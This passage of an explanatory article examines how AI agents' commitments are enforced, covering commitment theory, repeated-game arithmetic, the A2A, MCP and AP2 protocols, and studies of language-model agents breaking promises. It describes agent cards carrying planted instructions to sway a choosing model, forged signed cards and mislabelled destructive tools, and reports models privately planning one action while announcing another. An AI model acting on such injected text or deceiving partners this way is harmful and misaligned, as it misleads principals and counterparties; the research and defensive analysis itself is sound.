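| The seller makes its offer | Conditional | Does not exist yet |
| The buyer promises to pay on delivery | Detached | Conditional |
| The file arrives | Discharged | Detached |
| The buyer pays within a day | Discharged | Discharged |
| Or: the day passes without payment | Discharged | Violated |

The deadline matters because without one, a buyer that hasn't paid can always say it is about to. The order of events matters less, because a buyer that pays before the file arrives has discharged its commitment early.

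The diagram of the full life cycle in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* shows other ways a commitment can end. A commitment expires if its condition fails, and terminates if the creditor releases the debtor. The debtor can also cancel, but cancelling a commitment that is already detached violates it. The buyer can therefore withdraw without a violation before delivery, but not afterwards.

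Singh's 1999 paper points out that a debtor creates a commitment by making a statement but usually can't discharge it that way. A buyer that owes 100 credits and falsely writes "I have paid" still owes them. Under FIPA's definition, evaluating the same message means asking what the buyer believed when it sent it.

Researchers disagree about how easily a debtor should be able to withdraw. Singh reports that the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi wants the creditor to accept a commitment before it exists, partly because an agent could otherwise "commit" to harming someone. Singh lets the debtor create and cancel commitments at will, and regards requiring the creditor to accept a cancellation as a form of regimentation. Creditors can instead protect themselves by arranging consequences for improper cancellation beforehand. Singh's version suits fast trading because an offer stands from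 the moment the seller makes it, but a commitment doesn't bind the debtor if cancelling it has no consequences.

### What a record of commitments can prove

By Singh's definition, an agent complies if no exchange ends with it still owing a result that has fallen due. An observer can check this from messages and events alone, without seeing either agent's code. The observer doesn't have to be a central platform. Singh calls a commitment public even when only the two parties know of it, because it exists between them and not inside one agent's program.

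Argus shows how agents can keep such records themselves. Each agent stores the messages it has sent and received, and its software checks new messages against them. If an earlier message sets the price of order 17 at 100 credits, a later one cannot set a different price for the same order. A dishonest seller can switch off the check in its own software, but the buyer's software will still reject the second price. But an agent can check only the messages it has sent or received. If the seller tells the buyer 100 credits and tells a financing agent 120, the buyer and the financing agent won't notice the conflict until they compare records.

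If every message carries a digital signature, the seller can show anyone that the buyer promised to pay. To show a breach, it must also prove that the file arrived and the money did not. The platform's accounts can show that no payment was made, but if the file went over a private link, the seller needs a signed receipt to prove delivery, and a buyer that plans not to pay has no reason to sign one. The seller can limit its loss to one month's data by sending one month at a time and waiting for payment before sending the next.

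Even complete proof that an agent broke a commitment does not make it pay. Engineers new to commitments tend to ask how to guarantee that agents keep them. Singh calls the question misguided, because agents don't behave any better when nobody records their commitments. That is true, but a debtor that expects no consequences has little more reason to keep a recorded promise than an unrecorded one. Singh's own examples usually include a party that can impose consequences. eBay, for instance, might revoke a merchant's credentials or pursue fraud charges in court. Relying on such a party is already a middle course between environment enforcement and leaving agents to police their own rules. Without one, the agents have to act on the record themselves.

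### Agents that punish each other

Yan and colleagues distinguish enforcement by a single authority from social enforcement, in which some agents police others, and from self-enforcement, in which an agent applies the rules to itself. In their process for deciding on sanctions, an agent that detects a breach consults two stores of information before choosing a response. One contains the rules and possible sanctions, and the other contains past decisions about sanctions and their outcomes. A role called the Controller later checks whether the sanction worked. An agent could learn from the past decisions that one late payer needs only a reminder and that another pays only if fined.

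Their programming language describes sanctions separately from the rules, so the same breach can lead to different responses. In the Alice and Bob example, Alice is fined for missing her deadline only if she is not in an emergency. In a case like the dam operator's, a seller that knows about the storm can therefore deliver the data on credit and waive any penalty for late payment, without waiting for a platform to verify the emergency.

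Agents have few ways to punish one another, though. The unpaid seller can refuse further business, demand payment in advance or warn others, but it can't take 100 credits from the buyer's account. In Yan and colleagues' example, the last sanction removes Bob from the system, which only someone with control over it can do. A seller that punishes a late payer by refusing to deal with it also loses those sales, while every other seller benefits if the buyer improves, so each may prefer to leave the punishing to someone else.

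### When repeated dealings keep agents honest

Refusing to cooperate can be enough to enforce a rule if the agents expect to meet again. The standard model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents choose whether to keep or break their word. If both keep it, each scores 3, and if both break it, each scores 1. If only one breaks it, that agent scores 5 and the other scores 0. In a single round, an agent scores more by breaking its word whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other agent keeps its word, and 1 instead of 0 if the other breaks it.

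Now suppose that the agents play again and again, and that each counts the next round at a fraction *w* of the present one. We can read *w* as the probability that there will be another round. Both agents follow a policy of permanent retaliation. They keep their word until one of them breaks it, and after that both break it forever. An agent that is considering a breach compares two totals:

- Keeping its word: 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)
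- Breaking it now: 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

Multiplying both totals by 1 − *w* gives 3 for keeping and 5 − 4*w* for breaking. Keeping its word is at least as good if

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The numerator is the immediate gain from a breach, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from cheating a trusting partner and the payoff from mutual cheating. If *w* is 0.8, the agent earns 15 by keeping its word and 9 by breaking it. If *w* is 0.25, it earns 4 by keeping its word and about 5.3 by breaking it. Above the threshold, no outside enforcer is needed, but honesty isn't guaranteed. If each agent expects the other to cheat from the start, cheating is the best response for both, however large *w* is.

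The threshold also assumes that every deal has the same stakes. Suppose one deal is worth ten times as much as the others, so that a breach brings 50 and honesty 30. By breaching, the agent gains 20 at once and loses 2 in each later round, so honesty is the better choice only if *w* is at least 10/11, or about 0.91. This is the arithmetic behind the "last-mile betrayal" that Reid and colleagues describe, and a long record of small honest deals does not change the result.

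A known last round removes the threat of losing future deals. If the seller sends the rainfall data in twelve monthly parts and the two agents will never deal again, the buyer has nothing to lose by not paying for the twelfth. The seller foresees this and doesn't send that part. The buyer then has no reason to pay for the eleventh either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier part, back to the first. Real agents may not reason that far ahead, but the last exchange is still risky even if the first eleven go well.

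**Unseen breaches** raise the threshold. If the other agent notices a breach with probability *q*, the expected future loss is multiplied by *q*, and *w* has to be at least 1/(1 + *q*). If detection is certain, the minimum is 0.5, as before. If the buyer notices inaccurate data only a quarter of the time, the minimum is 0.8.

Under permanent retaliation, a single false alarm also ends cooperation for good. If a failed upload looks like a breach once in twenty rounds, honest agents cooperate for only about twenty rounds on average. A milder policy could be to retaliate for two rounds and then start afresh. The shorter punishment deters less, so *w* must be at least about 0.62.

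Retaliation doesn't deter cheating at any value of *w* if an agent can return under a new name and others trust it as a stranger. That agent can cheat in every round and score 5 each time, while an honest agent scores 3.

### Lasting identity, shared records and the choice of partners

One reply is to charge a fee of *f* points for each new identity. Cheating and then starting afresh stops being profitable once *f* reaches 2/*w*, which is 2.5 points when *w* is 0.8. Honest newcomers have to pay the fee too. Somebody also has to issue the identities and collect the fee, so agents in such a system can police their own promises but rely on an outside check for identity.

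Shared records help when an agent has many partners and rarely meets the same one twice in a row. If a seller deals with ten buyers in turn, with *w* at 0.9 for each round, and only the cheated buyer retaliates, the punishment begins ten rounds later, when the weight has fallen to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. This is below 0.5, so the seller gains by cheating. If all ten buyers learn of the breach at once, the punishment starts in the next round, where the weight is 0.9, and the seller no longer gains. Shared records can also weaken the last-round problem, because the seller's last deal with one buyer is rarely its last deal with anyone. These benefits depend on true reports, and a deceptive agent can file false ones.

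Agents can also choose whom to deal with. Singh holds that a customer is partly to blame if it relies on an untrustworthy merchant in a marketplace that does nothing about broken commitments. A cautious buyer can start with a small order and leave after a breach. If every other buyer avoids the seller too, the seller scores 0 in later rounds instead of 1, and the threshold for honesty falls from 0.5 to 0.4. But if the seller quickly finds a buyer that hasn't heard about the breach, it loses little when the first buyer leaves.

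The model shows only which behavior benefits an agent, and whether language-model agents act accordingly has to be tested in experiments. The reply about choosing partners also assumes that agents have a choice. A flood forecaster that needs figures from the only rain gauge in a valley has to deal with the gauge's owner, whatever the owner's record.

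## What current agent protocols check and what they take on an agent's word

To choose a partner, an agent must find candidates and learn about them, and most of what it learns comes from the candidates themselves. Three open protocols show how much of this information designers had built in checks for by late 2026. A2A connects one agent to another, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies when an agent spends its user's money.

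### A2A, from the agent card to the result

Google released A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Version 1.0 became final in March 2026, and in August the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, as Ghumare recounts. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents are opaque to one another and collaborate based on the capabilities they declare, without sharing their plans or tools. A buyer's agent sees the seller's card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but not which model the seller runs or where the seller gets its data.

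In the first step, discovery, the seller publishes its agent card at a fixed address on its website, and the buyer's software, the client, fetches it. The client can check the card's form, since version 1.0 defines 14 fields and requires eight of them, including a name, a description and a list of skills. It can't check the skills themselves, each of which consists of a name, a free-text description, some tags and a few sample requests. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data types, calls skills "largely a descriptive concept".

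A language model uses this free text to choose where to send work. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter describes an assistant built by the data company Eon. The assistant turns each card into a tool description, so an agent's description of itself determines when the assistant sends it a question. Eon later added a switch that stops the assistant from picking an agent unprompted but still lets users call that agent by name.

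Next, the client sends a request, such as "daily rainfall for this valley in 2025". The server checks the message format and the protocol version, and an encrypted connection protects the message in transit. If the card requires authentication, the server must also check the caller's credentials on every request, a rule already in a 2025 A2A Protocol specification. But authentication is optional, and credentials show only which account is calling. Schifter notes that A2A has no standard place to state which person is asking. Eon put that information in an identifier meant for tracking conversations. This works because Eon controls both ends, which a seller dealing with a stranger's agent does not. A2A also doesn't check whether the buyer's principal approved the purchase or can pay for it.

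The task then moves through states such as "working", "input required", "completed" and "failed". The software enforces the order of events, for example by rejecting a status update that arrives before the task exists. Pausing a task because it needs a credential or a person's approval does not itself authorise anything.

But the agent doing the work decides which state to report. In a sample agent that Ghumare reproduces, the agent sends its result and then reports the task as completed, and nothing outside the agent checks either message. A deceptive seller can report completion without having done the work, or report failure because another buyer offered more. Unlike most of Singh's commitments, an A2A task ends when the agent that owes the work says it has.

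The last step is the result, which may be text, a file, a link or structured data. The client can confirm that a file arrived and has the right type, but A2A does not check whether the contents are true. Eon found that even honest results were hard to verify. A reader can't check the number in an answer like "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week", so Eon wrote an extension that sends information about the data's origin with the answer. The reader can examine that information, but it also comes from the agent that gave the answer.

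### What a signed card proves

A2A lets an agent's operator sign its card. As Ghumare explains, the operator's software first puts the card into a standard form, with a fixed order of fields and no stray spaces, so the same card always produces the same text. It then signs that text with a private key that only the operator holds. The client puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even one character of the content, the check fails.

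If the check succeeds, the client knows that the holder of a particular key signed this exact card. The documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents, notes that the signature still protects the card after a registry has stored it and passed it on. An encrypted connection protects the card only during the transfer. Checking the signature would reveal, for example, that someone had altered the address in a trusted seller's card to divert its customers.

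The signature doesn't show who holds the key. A fraudster can copy a well-known seller's card, change the address and sign the copy with a new key, and the signature will be valid. The client can detect the fraud only if it has a record of which key belongs to the real seller. Ghumare therefore treats deciding whether to trust the organisation behind a key as a separate step after verifying the signature.

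The card's claims may also be false. A seller with no rain gauges can sign a card that offers "daily rainfall from 40 gauges". Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, note that even a legitimate provider's correctly signed card may exaggerate its skills or contain text meant to sway the model that reads it. Because the signature covers only the card, the operator can also replace the program behind it the next day without invalidating the signature. If the data turn out to be invented, though, the buyer can show an arbiter the seller's signature on the false claim.

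### What 310 public cards contained

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also examined what agents publish about themselves. They tried to fetch an agent card from each of 36.1 million registered domains taken from a public index of the web, and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Two annotators independently labelled each card benign, suspicious or malicious, based only on its text. They agreed on 300 cards and disagreed on whether the other ten were benign or suspicious. After discussion, the final labels were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

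The malicious card was for a cryptocurrency analysis agent. Along with ordinary advertising claims, it included an instruction to recommend this agent above others. A person might skim past the instruction as marketing, but a model choosing between agents may follow it.

The researchers then built a filter called SECCARD. It checks that a card has the required fields, uses fixed rules to look for signs such as disguised characters or suspicious links, and then asks a language model to judge the text. They tested nine models as judges on three sets of cards. The first set was the 310 real cards, among which the judge had to find the 28 that were suspicious or malicious. For the second, they made ten altered versions of each of 60 benign cards, one for each type of manipulation they had identified. The third was 260 manipulative cards that a language model wrote from scratch.

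| Judge | Real cards: untrustworthy ones caught | Real cards: benign ones flagged | Altered cards caught | Invented cards caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 81.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 25.8% |

The results depend on which model acts as the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught every untrustworthy real card but would have rejected almost half of the honest agents. GPT-5.5 agreed best with the annotators, but 14 of the 39 real cards it flagged were benign. Most models were worse at catching exaggerated claims than open instructions. On the invented cards, the judges caught between 17% and 86% of attempts to win a higher ranking through exaggeration.

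These figures measure how well a filter recognises manipulative text, which is a narrower problem than detecting lies. The annotators did not test whether an agent had the skills on its card, so a card labelled "benign" may still be false. The seller that offers data from 40 non-existent gauges could describe them modestly and consistently enough that neither an annotator nor a judge would suspect it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that a provider with a benign card may still behave badly once work begins. They also did not test how often the manipulative cards would have fooled an agent choosing a provider.

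The small number of published cards suggests that public adoption of A2A is far behind the number of organisations that back it. An open market in which agents find unfamiliar agents on the web hardly exists yet. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found 65 organisations that published a card in August, of which only ten published one that a client following the standard could read. Its sample and test differ from those of the earlier count, so the two results don't contradict each other. A2A Protocol reports production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, and built-in support from the major cloud providers. Much of that use may be invisible from outside, since companies can exchange cards privately, as Eon does with its own agents.

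### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and it has become the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. An MCP server offers tools, such as a database search, and the agent's model chooses which to call.

As in A2A, the checks mostly concern form. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, requires the server to validate whatever an agent sends to a tool. A tool can also have an output schema, which the server must follow and the client should check. One example is a weather tool that has to return a temperature, a description of conditions and a humidity percentage. A temperature of 22.5 degrees would fit this schema even if the actual temperature were 30.

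A server can also attach hints about a tool's behaviour, such as that it only reads data. Under the specification, clients must treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The maintainers recount the debate behind this rule on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026). Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a hint that it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer thought clients should ignore all hints from untrusted servers. The compromise was to let each client decide how much weight to give a hint. If a tool has no hints, the default assumption is that it may destroy data and contact outside systems.

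The maintainers acknowledge that a server can label a tool as read-only and still have it delete the user's files. They recommend network controls or a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach, when a guarantee is needed. They distinguish hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which are enforced, and want contracts handled outside the hints. A read-only label is an agent-asserted rule that becomes environment-enforced when a sandbox blocks writing.

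Hints are still useful between parties that already trust each other. A company that runs its own servers can let its agents use read-only tools without asking a person to confirm each call. Between strangers, skipping confirmation makes sense only if the client has another reason to believe the hint. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. According to the maintainers, developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes.

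The July 2026 version also removed sessions, which let a server remember a client from one request to the next. Each request now carries the client's name and version, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. The name is unverified, so the server has to check the caller's credentials separately. SecurityWeek says the new version moves critical security duties from the protocol to developers and operators, though the protocol had never enforced much of this itself. *Tool Metadata Poisoning* quotes the November 2025 specification as acknowledging that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level.

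A caller can usually check more of what it receives through MCP than through A2A. Schifter explains that an MCP server returns rows of data and leaves the caller to interpret them, while an agent reached through A2A decides which tables to combine and what a term means. A buyer who receives a seller's gauge readings through MCP can look for gaps or impossible values, but has much less to examine if the seller's agent replies through A2A that "rainfall was 12% below average".

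### AP2 and its signed mandates

AP2 is designed on the assumption that the agent may be the attacker. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all validation to run in ordinary deterministic code, even where a language model handles the rest of a participant's communication. The protocol relies mainly on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how it pays.

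Suppose a user wants rainfall data and won't be present when the agent buys them. The purchase then works as follows:

1. The shopping agent drafts two "open" mandates that state the user's limits, such as one year of rainfall data for a named valley, at most 100 credits, by tonight.
2. A trusted surface, an interface that no language model operates, shows the drafts to the user, who signs them. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so that another agent can't use them.
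3. The agent finds an offer, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the goods and the price, say 95 credits.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for this purchase. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short code computed from its contents that would no longer match if anyone changed them.
5. The company that holds the user's payment details compares the payment with the user's limits before it releases a payment credential. The merchant does the same for the goods, and its payment processor checks that the credential is for this checkout.
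6. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

In Ghosh's refund example, a mandate signed by Alice would let the receiving agent check her approval without trusting the sender. If the shopping agent tries to spend 120 credits, the check against the signed limit fails, whatever the agent writes about what its user wants. The mandates also protect honest merchants, because a user who falsely denies approving a purchase has to explain the signature. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what the user and each company saw.

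A valid mandate and receipt don't show whether the seller delivered what the user wanted. The merchant's receipt records only that it accepted or rejected the mandate, so a seller can issue a valid receipt for 95 credits and then deliver invented figures or nothing at all. A shopping agent can also stay within the mandate's limits and still buy the worst of five datasets because that seller's web page contained planted instructions. The limits protect the user only insofar as they describe what the user wants, and a requirement like "a reliable source" is much harder to check than "at most 100 credits".

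Some of AP2's rules also depend partly on the shopping agent to follow them. After presenting one open mandate, the agent must not present another until it receives a rejection, because it could otherwise use the same permission for several purchases. A merchant can't see what the agent has shown to other merchants. The company that holds the payment details can more easily notice a repeat, but only if all the payments go through it.

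AP2 also allows one company to play several or all of the roles. If the same firm runs the shopping agent, the trusted surface and the payment account, its checks can still stop a malfunctioning agent, but they offer little protection against the firm itself. The specification does not cover how to resolve disputes, how long the parties must keep the evidence, or how one shopping agent might pass its mandate to another.

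Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with more than 60 supporting organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, as Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce* reported. In April 2026, the protocol went to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. In July 2026, however, Lumar, whose software checks how ready websites are for agents, classed AP2 as in "early pilots" and knew of no verified production deployment by a third party.

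### What each check leaves open

The table sorts the main rules of the three protocols by who checks them.

| Protocol | Rule | Who checks | What a liar can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | The card has the required fields | The client | List skills it lacks |
| A2A | Nobody has altered the card | The client, if the operator signed the card | Sign false claims with its own key |
| A2A | The caller has permission to use the agent | The server, if the card asks for authentication | Use valid credentials for a purchase its principal never approved |
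| A2A | The task goes through its states in a permitted order | The software on both sides | Report "completed" for work it has not done |
| A2A | The result is accurate | Nobody within the protocol | Send invented figures |
| MCP | Inputs and outputs have the right form | The server for inputs, the client for outputs | Return false values in the right form |
| MCP | A tool behaves as its hints describe | Nobody within the protocol, though a client can add a sandbox | Label a destructive tool as read-only |
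| AP2 | A purchase stays within the user's limits | The merchant and the holder of the payment details | Make a bad purchase within the limits |
| AP2 | The goods match their description | Nobody within the protocol, though signed records help in a dispute | Take the money and deliver bad data |

AP2 is the only one of the three protocols that enforces a rule about what an agent may agree to on its user's behalf. It can do this because the user's limits and the merchant's price are both signed records that a program can compare. A program can't check the accuracy of the rainfall data this way, because there is no second record to compare with the seller's claim.

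### Six grounds for trusting an agent

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) offers another way to compare these protocols, by distinguishing six grounds on which one agent might trust another. The paper predates A2A 1.0 and AP2 0.2, so the table classifies the protocols by their current specifications.

| Ground | What trust rests on | A2A | MCP | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A credential that others can verify | Login credentials, where the card asks for them | The caller's access credentials | The user's signed mandate |
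| Claim | The agent's description of itself | Agent card | Tool descriptions and hints | The merchant's description of the goods |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence | Optional signature on the card | None for a tool's behaviour | Signatures and hashes on mandates, checkouts and receipts |
| Stake | Collateral that the agent can lose | None | None | None |
| Reputation | Other parties' experience with the agent | None | None | None |
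| Constraint | Limits on what the agent can do | Access permissions | Access permissions, plus any sandbox the client adds | The user's limits on goods and price |

A2A relies mainly on claims, and so does MCP unless the client adds its own constraints. AP2 combines brief, proof and constraint, but still relies on claims about the quality of the goods.

None of the three protocols provides for stake or reputation, the two grounds that give an agent something to lose if its lie is discovered. The penalty *s* is therefore zero within the protocol, so even certain detection doesn't deter a breach. Any penalty has to come from outside, for instance from a court, a card company or a marketplace that expels the seller. Other standards are designed to fill this gap, including ERC-8004, a proposal for keeping agents' reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

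Adding a reputation score would not be enough for a buyer to decide whom to trust. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes an agent's public reputation from trust, the private threshold a client sets for a particular task. An agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, so a seller with a perfect record on small datasets may still not meet a flood forecaster's needs.

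### Why the designers leave rules out

These omissions are mostly deliberate. A protocol with few rules can connect systems that share no owner, software or authority. Eon needed to connect its assistant to three outside agents. It could have written custom connections for two of them, because it had built them. The third was an agent that a customer's team might build, on a framework Eon doesn't run and with code Eon would never see. Schifter writes that this called for a contract "neither side wrote for the other", and A2A provided one. A customer can now add an agent by pasting in an address and credentials.

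Rules about meaning would make such connections harder. Even within one company that uses Eon's assistant, teams and regions can define "active customer" differently. Before a protocol could check whether an answer about active customers was correct, someone would have to decide which definition applies. Two strangers' agents would have to agree on what "accurate rainfall data" means before their first exchange.

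MCP's maintainers made a similar choice when they kept behavioural hints optional so that servers would stay easy to write. They say that, as a result, many servers provide no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. A protocol with few requirements leaves checking to each participant, and some participants don't do it.

Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, tested software for two protocols, CORAL and ACP, against a list of 14 kinds of vulnerability. ACP supports signed messages but doesn't require them, and configurations without strict checking were open to tampering and data leaks. Mandatory signatures would have helped. CORAL had a sounder design, but its public software had serious faults in how the gateway authenticated and authorised users. Adding rules to CORAL's specification would not fix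 these faults, because the specification was already good and the code failed to follow it. Louck and colleagues compared A2A only through the published literature, so their tests don't show how secure A2A software is.

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, argue that current protocols lack a governance layer. They checked A2A, MCP, ACP, ERC-8004 and a routing protocol called ANP for six functions that a self-governing group of agents needs: membership, deliberation, voting, a record of dissent, escalation to humans, and an audit trail. No protocol fully supported any of the six, and all five lacked voting, a record of dissent and escalation to humans entirely. A2A allows extensions that could add such functions, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed one.

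Some of these gaps matter little for a sale. For example, a buyer and a seller don't need to vote. Kang and Diponegoro also apply a strict standard when they count human escalation as absent from A2A. An A2A task can pause until a person approves it, but their standard requires the protocol to define when a decision has to go to a person, and A2A doesn't. Their taxonomy also treats enforcing norms as part of deliberation and voting, so it doesn't separately cover who acts when an agent breaks a rule.

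The missing audit trail is more serious when two agents trade with each other. A2A does not require a log that would reveal whether its entries were later changed, so after a dispute each side may present its own version of the task's history. Kang and Diponegoro gave MCP partial credit for auditing, in part because its sessions kept a record of the connection. But they assessed the November 2025 version, and the July 2026 version has no sessions.

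The case for a thin protocol is strong for rules about quality and meaning, because strangers would need an arbiter they both accept to enforce them. It is weaker for signatures, because a client can check a signed card without a shared authority, using a public key from the seller's own website. Mandatory signatures would burden small operators, who would have to manage their keys, but would not require anyone to agree on what "accurate" means.

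## Do AI agents keep promises that nothing enforces?

None of these protocols makes a seller deliver what it has promised. How much this matters depends on what agents do when they would gain by breaking a promise, which is the first question that divides supporters of outside checks from supporters of agent-asserted rules. If agents usually keep their word anyway, checking every deal adds cost and delay for little benefit. But if they break promises whenever they would gain from it, a stranger's promise is worth little unless something backs it up.

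### The incentive to break a promise

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, measure the temptation with a subtraction:

incentive to break = best payoff from deviating − payoff from keeping the promise

Both payoffs assume that all the other agents keep their promises.

Suppose four agents have 5 tokens each and promise to put all of them into a common pot. The pot then doubles, and the agents share it equally. If everyone keeps the promise, the pot grows from 20 to 40 and each agent gets 10. If one agent puts in nothing, the pot grows from 15 to 30 and each share is 7.5. The agent that broke the promise also has the 5 tokens it held back, so it ends with 12.5, which is 2.5 more than it would have had by keeping the promise. The other three lose 2.5 each, and the group's total falls from 40 to 35.

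Economists call this a public-goods game. Each token an agent puts in the pot returns only half a token to that agent, so it ends with more tokens if it holds them back, whatever the others do. But if all four agents hold everything back, each ends with the 5 tokens it started with.

### Enforced moves and free promises in Diplomacy

Before language-model agents were common, researchers studied unenforced promises in the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Each turn, players negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. An adjudicator, often a program, carries out only the legal orders. Players need agreements because an attack often fails without a neighbour's support, but no rule makes them keep the agreements they make.

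In a 2022 paper in *Nature Communications*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind built agents that could agree on joint moves. When agreements were binding, these agents did better than agents that could not make any. The researchers then added deviators, which made an agreement and then chose their best moves assuming the partner would keep it. The deviators beat the honest agents. They lost much of their advantage when the honest agents retaliated, especially when those agents changed their own play to hurt the deviator as well as refusing new agreements. A deviator that learned to play against retaliating agents kept most of its agreements.

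The game Diplomacy is unusually well suited to retaliation because everyone can see a breach when orders become public at the end of the turn, and a player can't leave and return under another name. A buyer of rainfall data, by contrast, can resell it without being seen and can return under another name.

Cicero, which Meta presented in the same year, negotiated with human players in ordinary language. In 40 anonymous online games, it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. A planning program chose its moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit them. Cicero's designers tied its messages to the moves it intended when it sent them, and described Cicero as largely honest. But the planner could change the moves later, whatever Cicero had told its partners. An agent that sends FIPA's "agree" can likewise act differently later. A 2024 survey of AI deception by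 Park and colleagues describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, planned with Germany to attack England and then offered to defend England.

### Promises that the researchers assigned

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* tested nine language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six one-shot games, including a public-goods game. In a one-shot game, the players act once and never meet again. The prompt gave each model the rules, its own public announcement and the other players' announcements, then asked for its real action. The models faced no penalty for departing from their announcements, and on average they did so in 56.6% of cases. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B, one of the smaller models, to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

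Breaking a promise sometimes helped everyone. In the fishing game, three agents share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total, leaving them all with nothing. Suppose the model has announced two fish and the others have announced four each. If all three keep their promises, they catch ten fish and the lake collapses, but the model can prevent this by catching only one. The models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain at the group's expense.

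The models rarely described their actions as breaking a promise. Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the reasoning for 20,428 cases where a model departed from its announcement. About half of the explanations did not mention the announcement, and only 16% used words such as "lie" or "break promise" or treated the announcement as a matter of strategy. In one of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took five fish after an announcement of zero and noted that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules".

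Shi and colleagues conclude that agents break promises more often because they pursue the payoff without reflecting than because they set out to deceive. The evidence for this is fairly weak because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, which can leave out things that affected the choice. If they are right, a monitor that searches an agent's reasoning for signs of deceit would miss most broken promises.

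The study's main limitation is that the researchers chose the announcements, so "lying" here means departing from words that the model did not choose. This gave every model the same temptations, and Shi and colleagues argue that a model that departs from an assigned promise would probably depart from its own. That is plausible, but giving no tokens after an assigned promise of 5 is weak evidence of dishonesty if the model would never have made that promise. The prompt also told each model that its goal was to maximise its payout, so keeping a costly promise meant disobeying an instruction.

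The overall rate of 56.6% also depends on which announcements the researchers assigned. In the public-goods game, these ranged evenly from zero to five tokens. A model that ignored them and always gave nothing would depart from five in six, or 83%, which is the rate for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B. If the researchers had assigned only announcements of zero tokens, the same behaviour would have matched every announcement. The 56.6% therefore doesn't estimate how often agents lie in general. The differences between models are more informative, because all nine faced the same cases. Qwen3-30B, for example, never departed from its announcement in the public-goods game, even though doing so would usually have earned it more.

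### Promises that the agents chose

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, let agents write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and chose its action after seeing the others' announcements. The agents then saw what everyone had done. Each agent rated how much it trusted the others, and its ratings became part of its prompt for the next round.

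When all five agents in a group ran on the same model, they broke almost half of their announcements. In about 79% of these cases, the agent had privately planned one action, announced another and then followed its plan. The share was above 99% for GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick in the diner's dilemma, but only 4.5% for GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, where it mostly changed its plan after seeing the other agents' announcements.

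This is better evidence of deception than the one-shot study offers, because the agents wrote down one intention and then publicly stated another. However, a plan is generated text and may not reflect how the model really chooses. The prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

No model was honest or dishonest across the board. The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke in the same-model groups.

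| Game | The difficulty | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Diners split the bill equally, so each pays only a fifth of the price of an expensive dish | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol bar | Going out is pleasant only if fewer than half the agents go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Fishing | The lake collapses if the agents catch more than 15 fish in total | 74% | 54% | 10% |
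| Volunteer's dilemma | One agent must give up a small gain, or all suffer a large loss | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | An agent that gives nothing still shares the pot | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest link | The reward depends on the lowest effort, and effort is costly | 15% | 0% | 25% |

Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in the weakest-link game, where it had no reason to break them. If all five agents announce full effort and keep to it, each earns 5, and an agent that does less earns less. The model's perfect record there doesn't show how it would act when it could gain by breaking an announcement, and in the volunteer's dilemma it broke 62% of its announcements.

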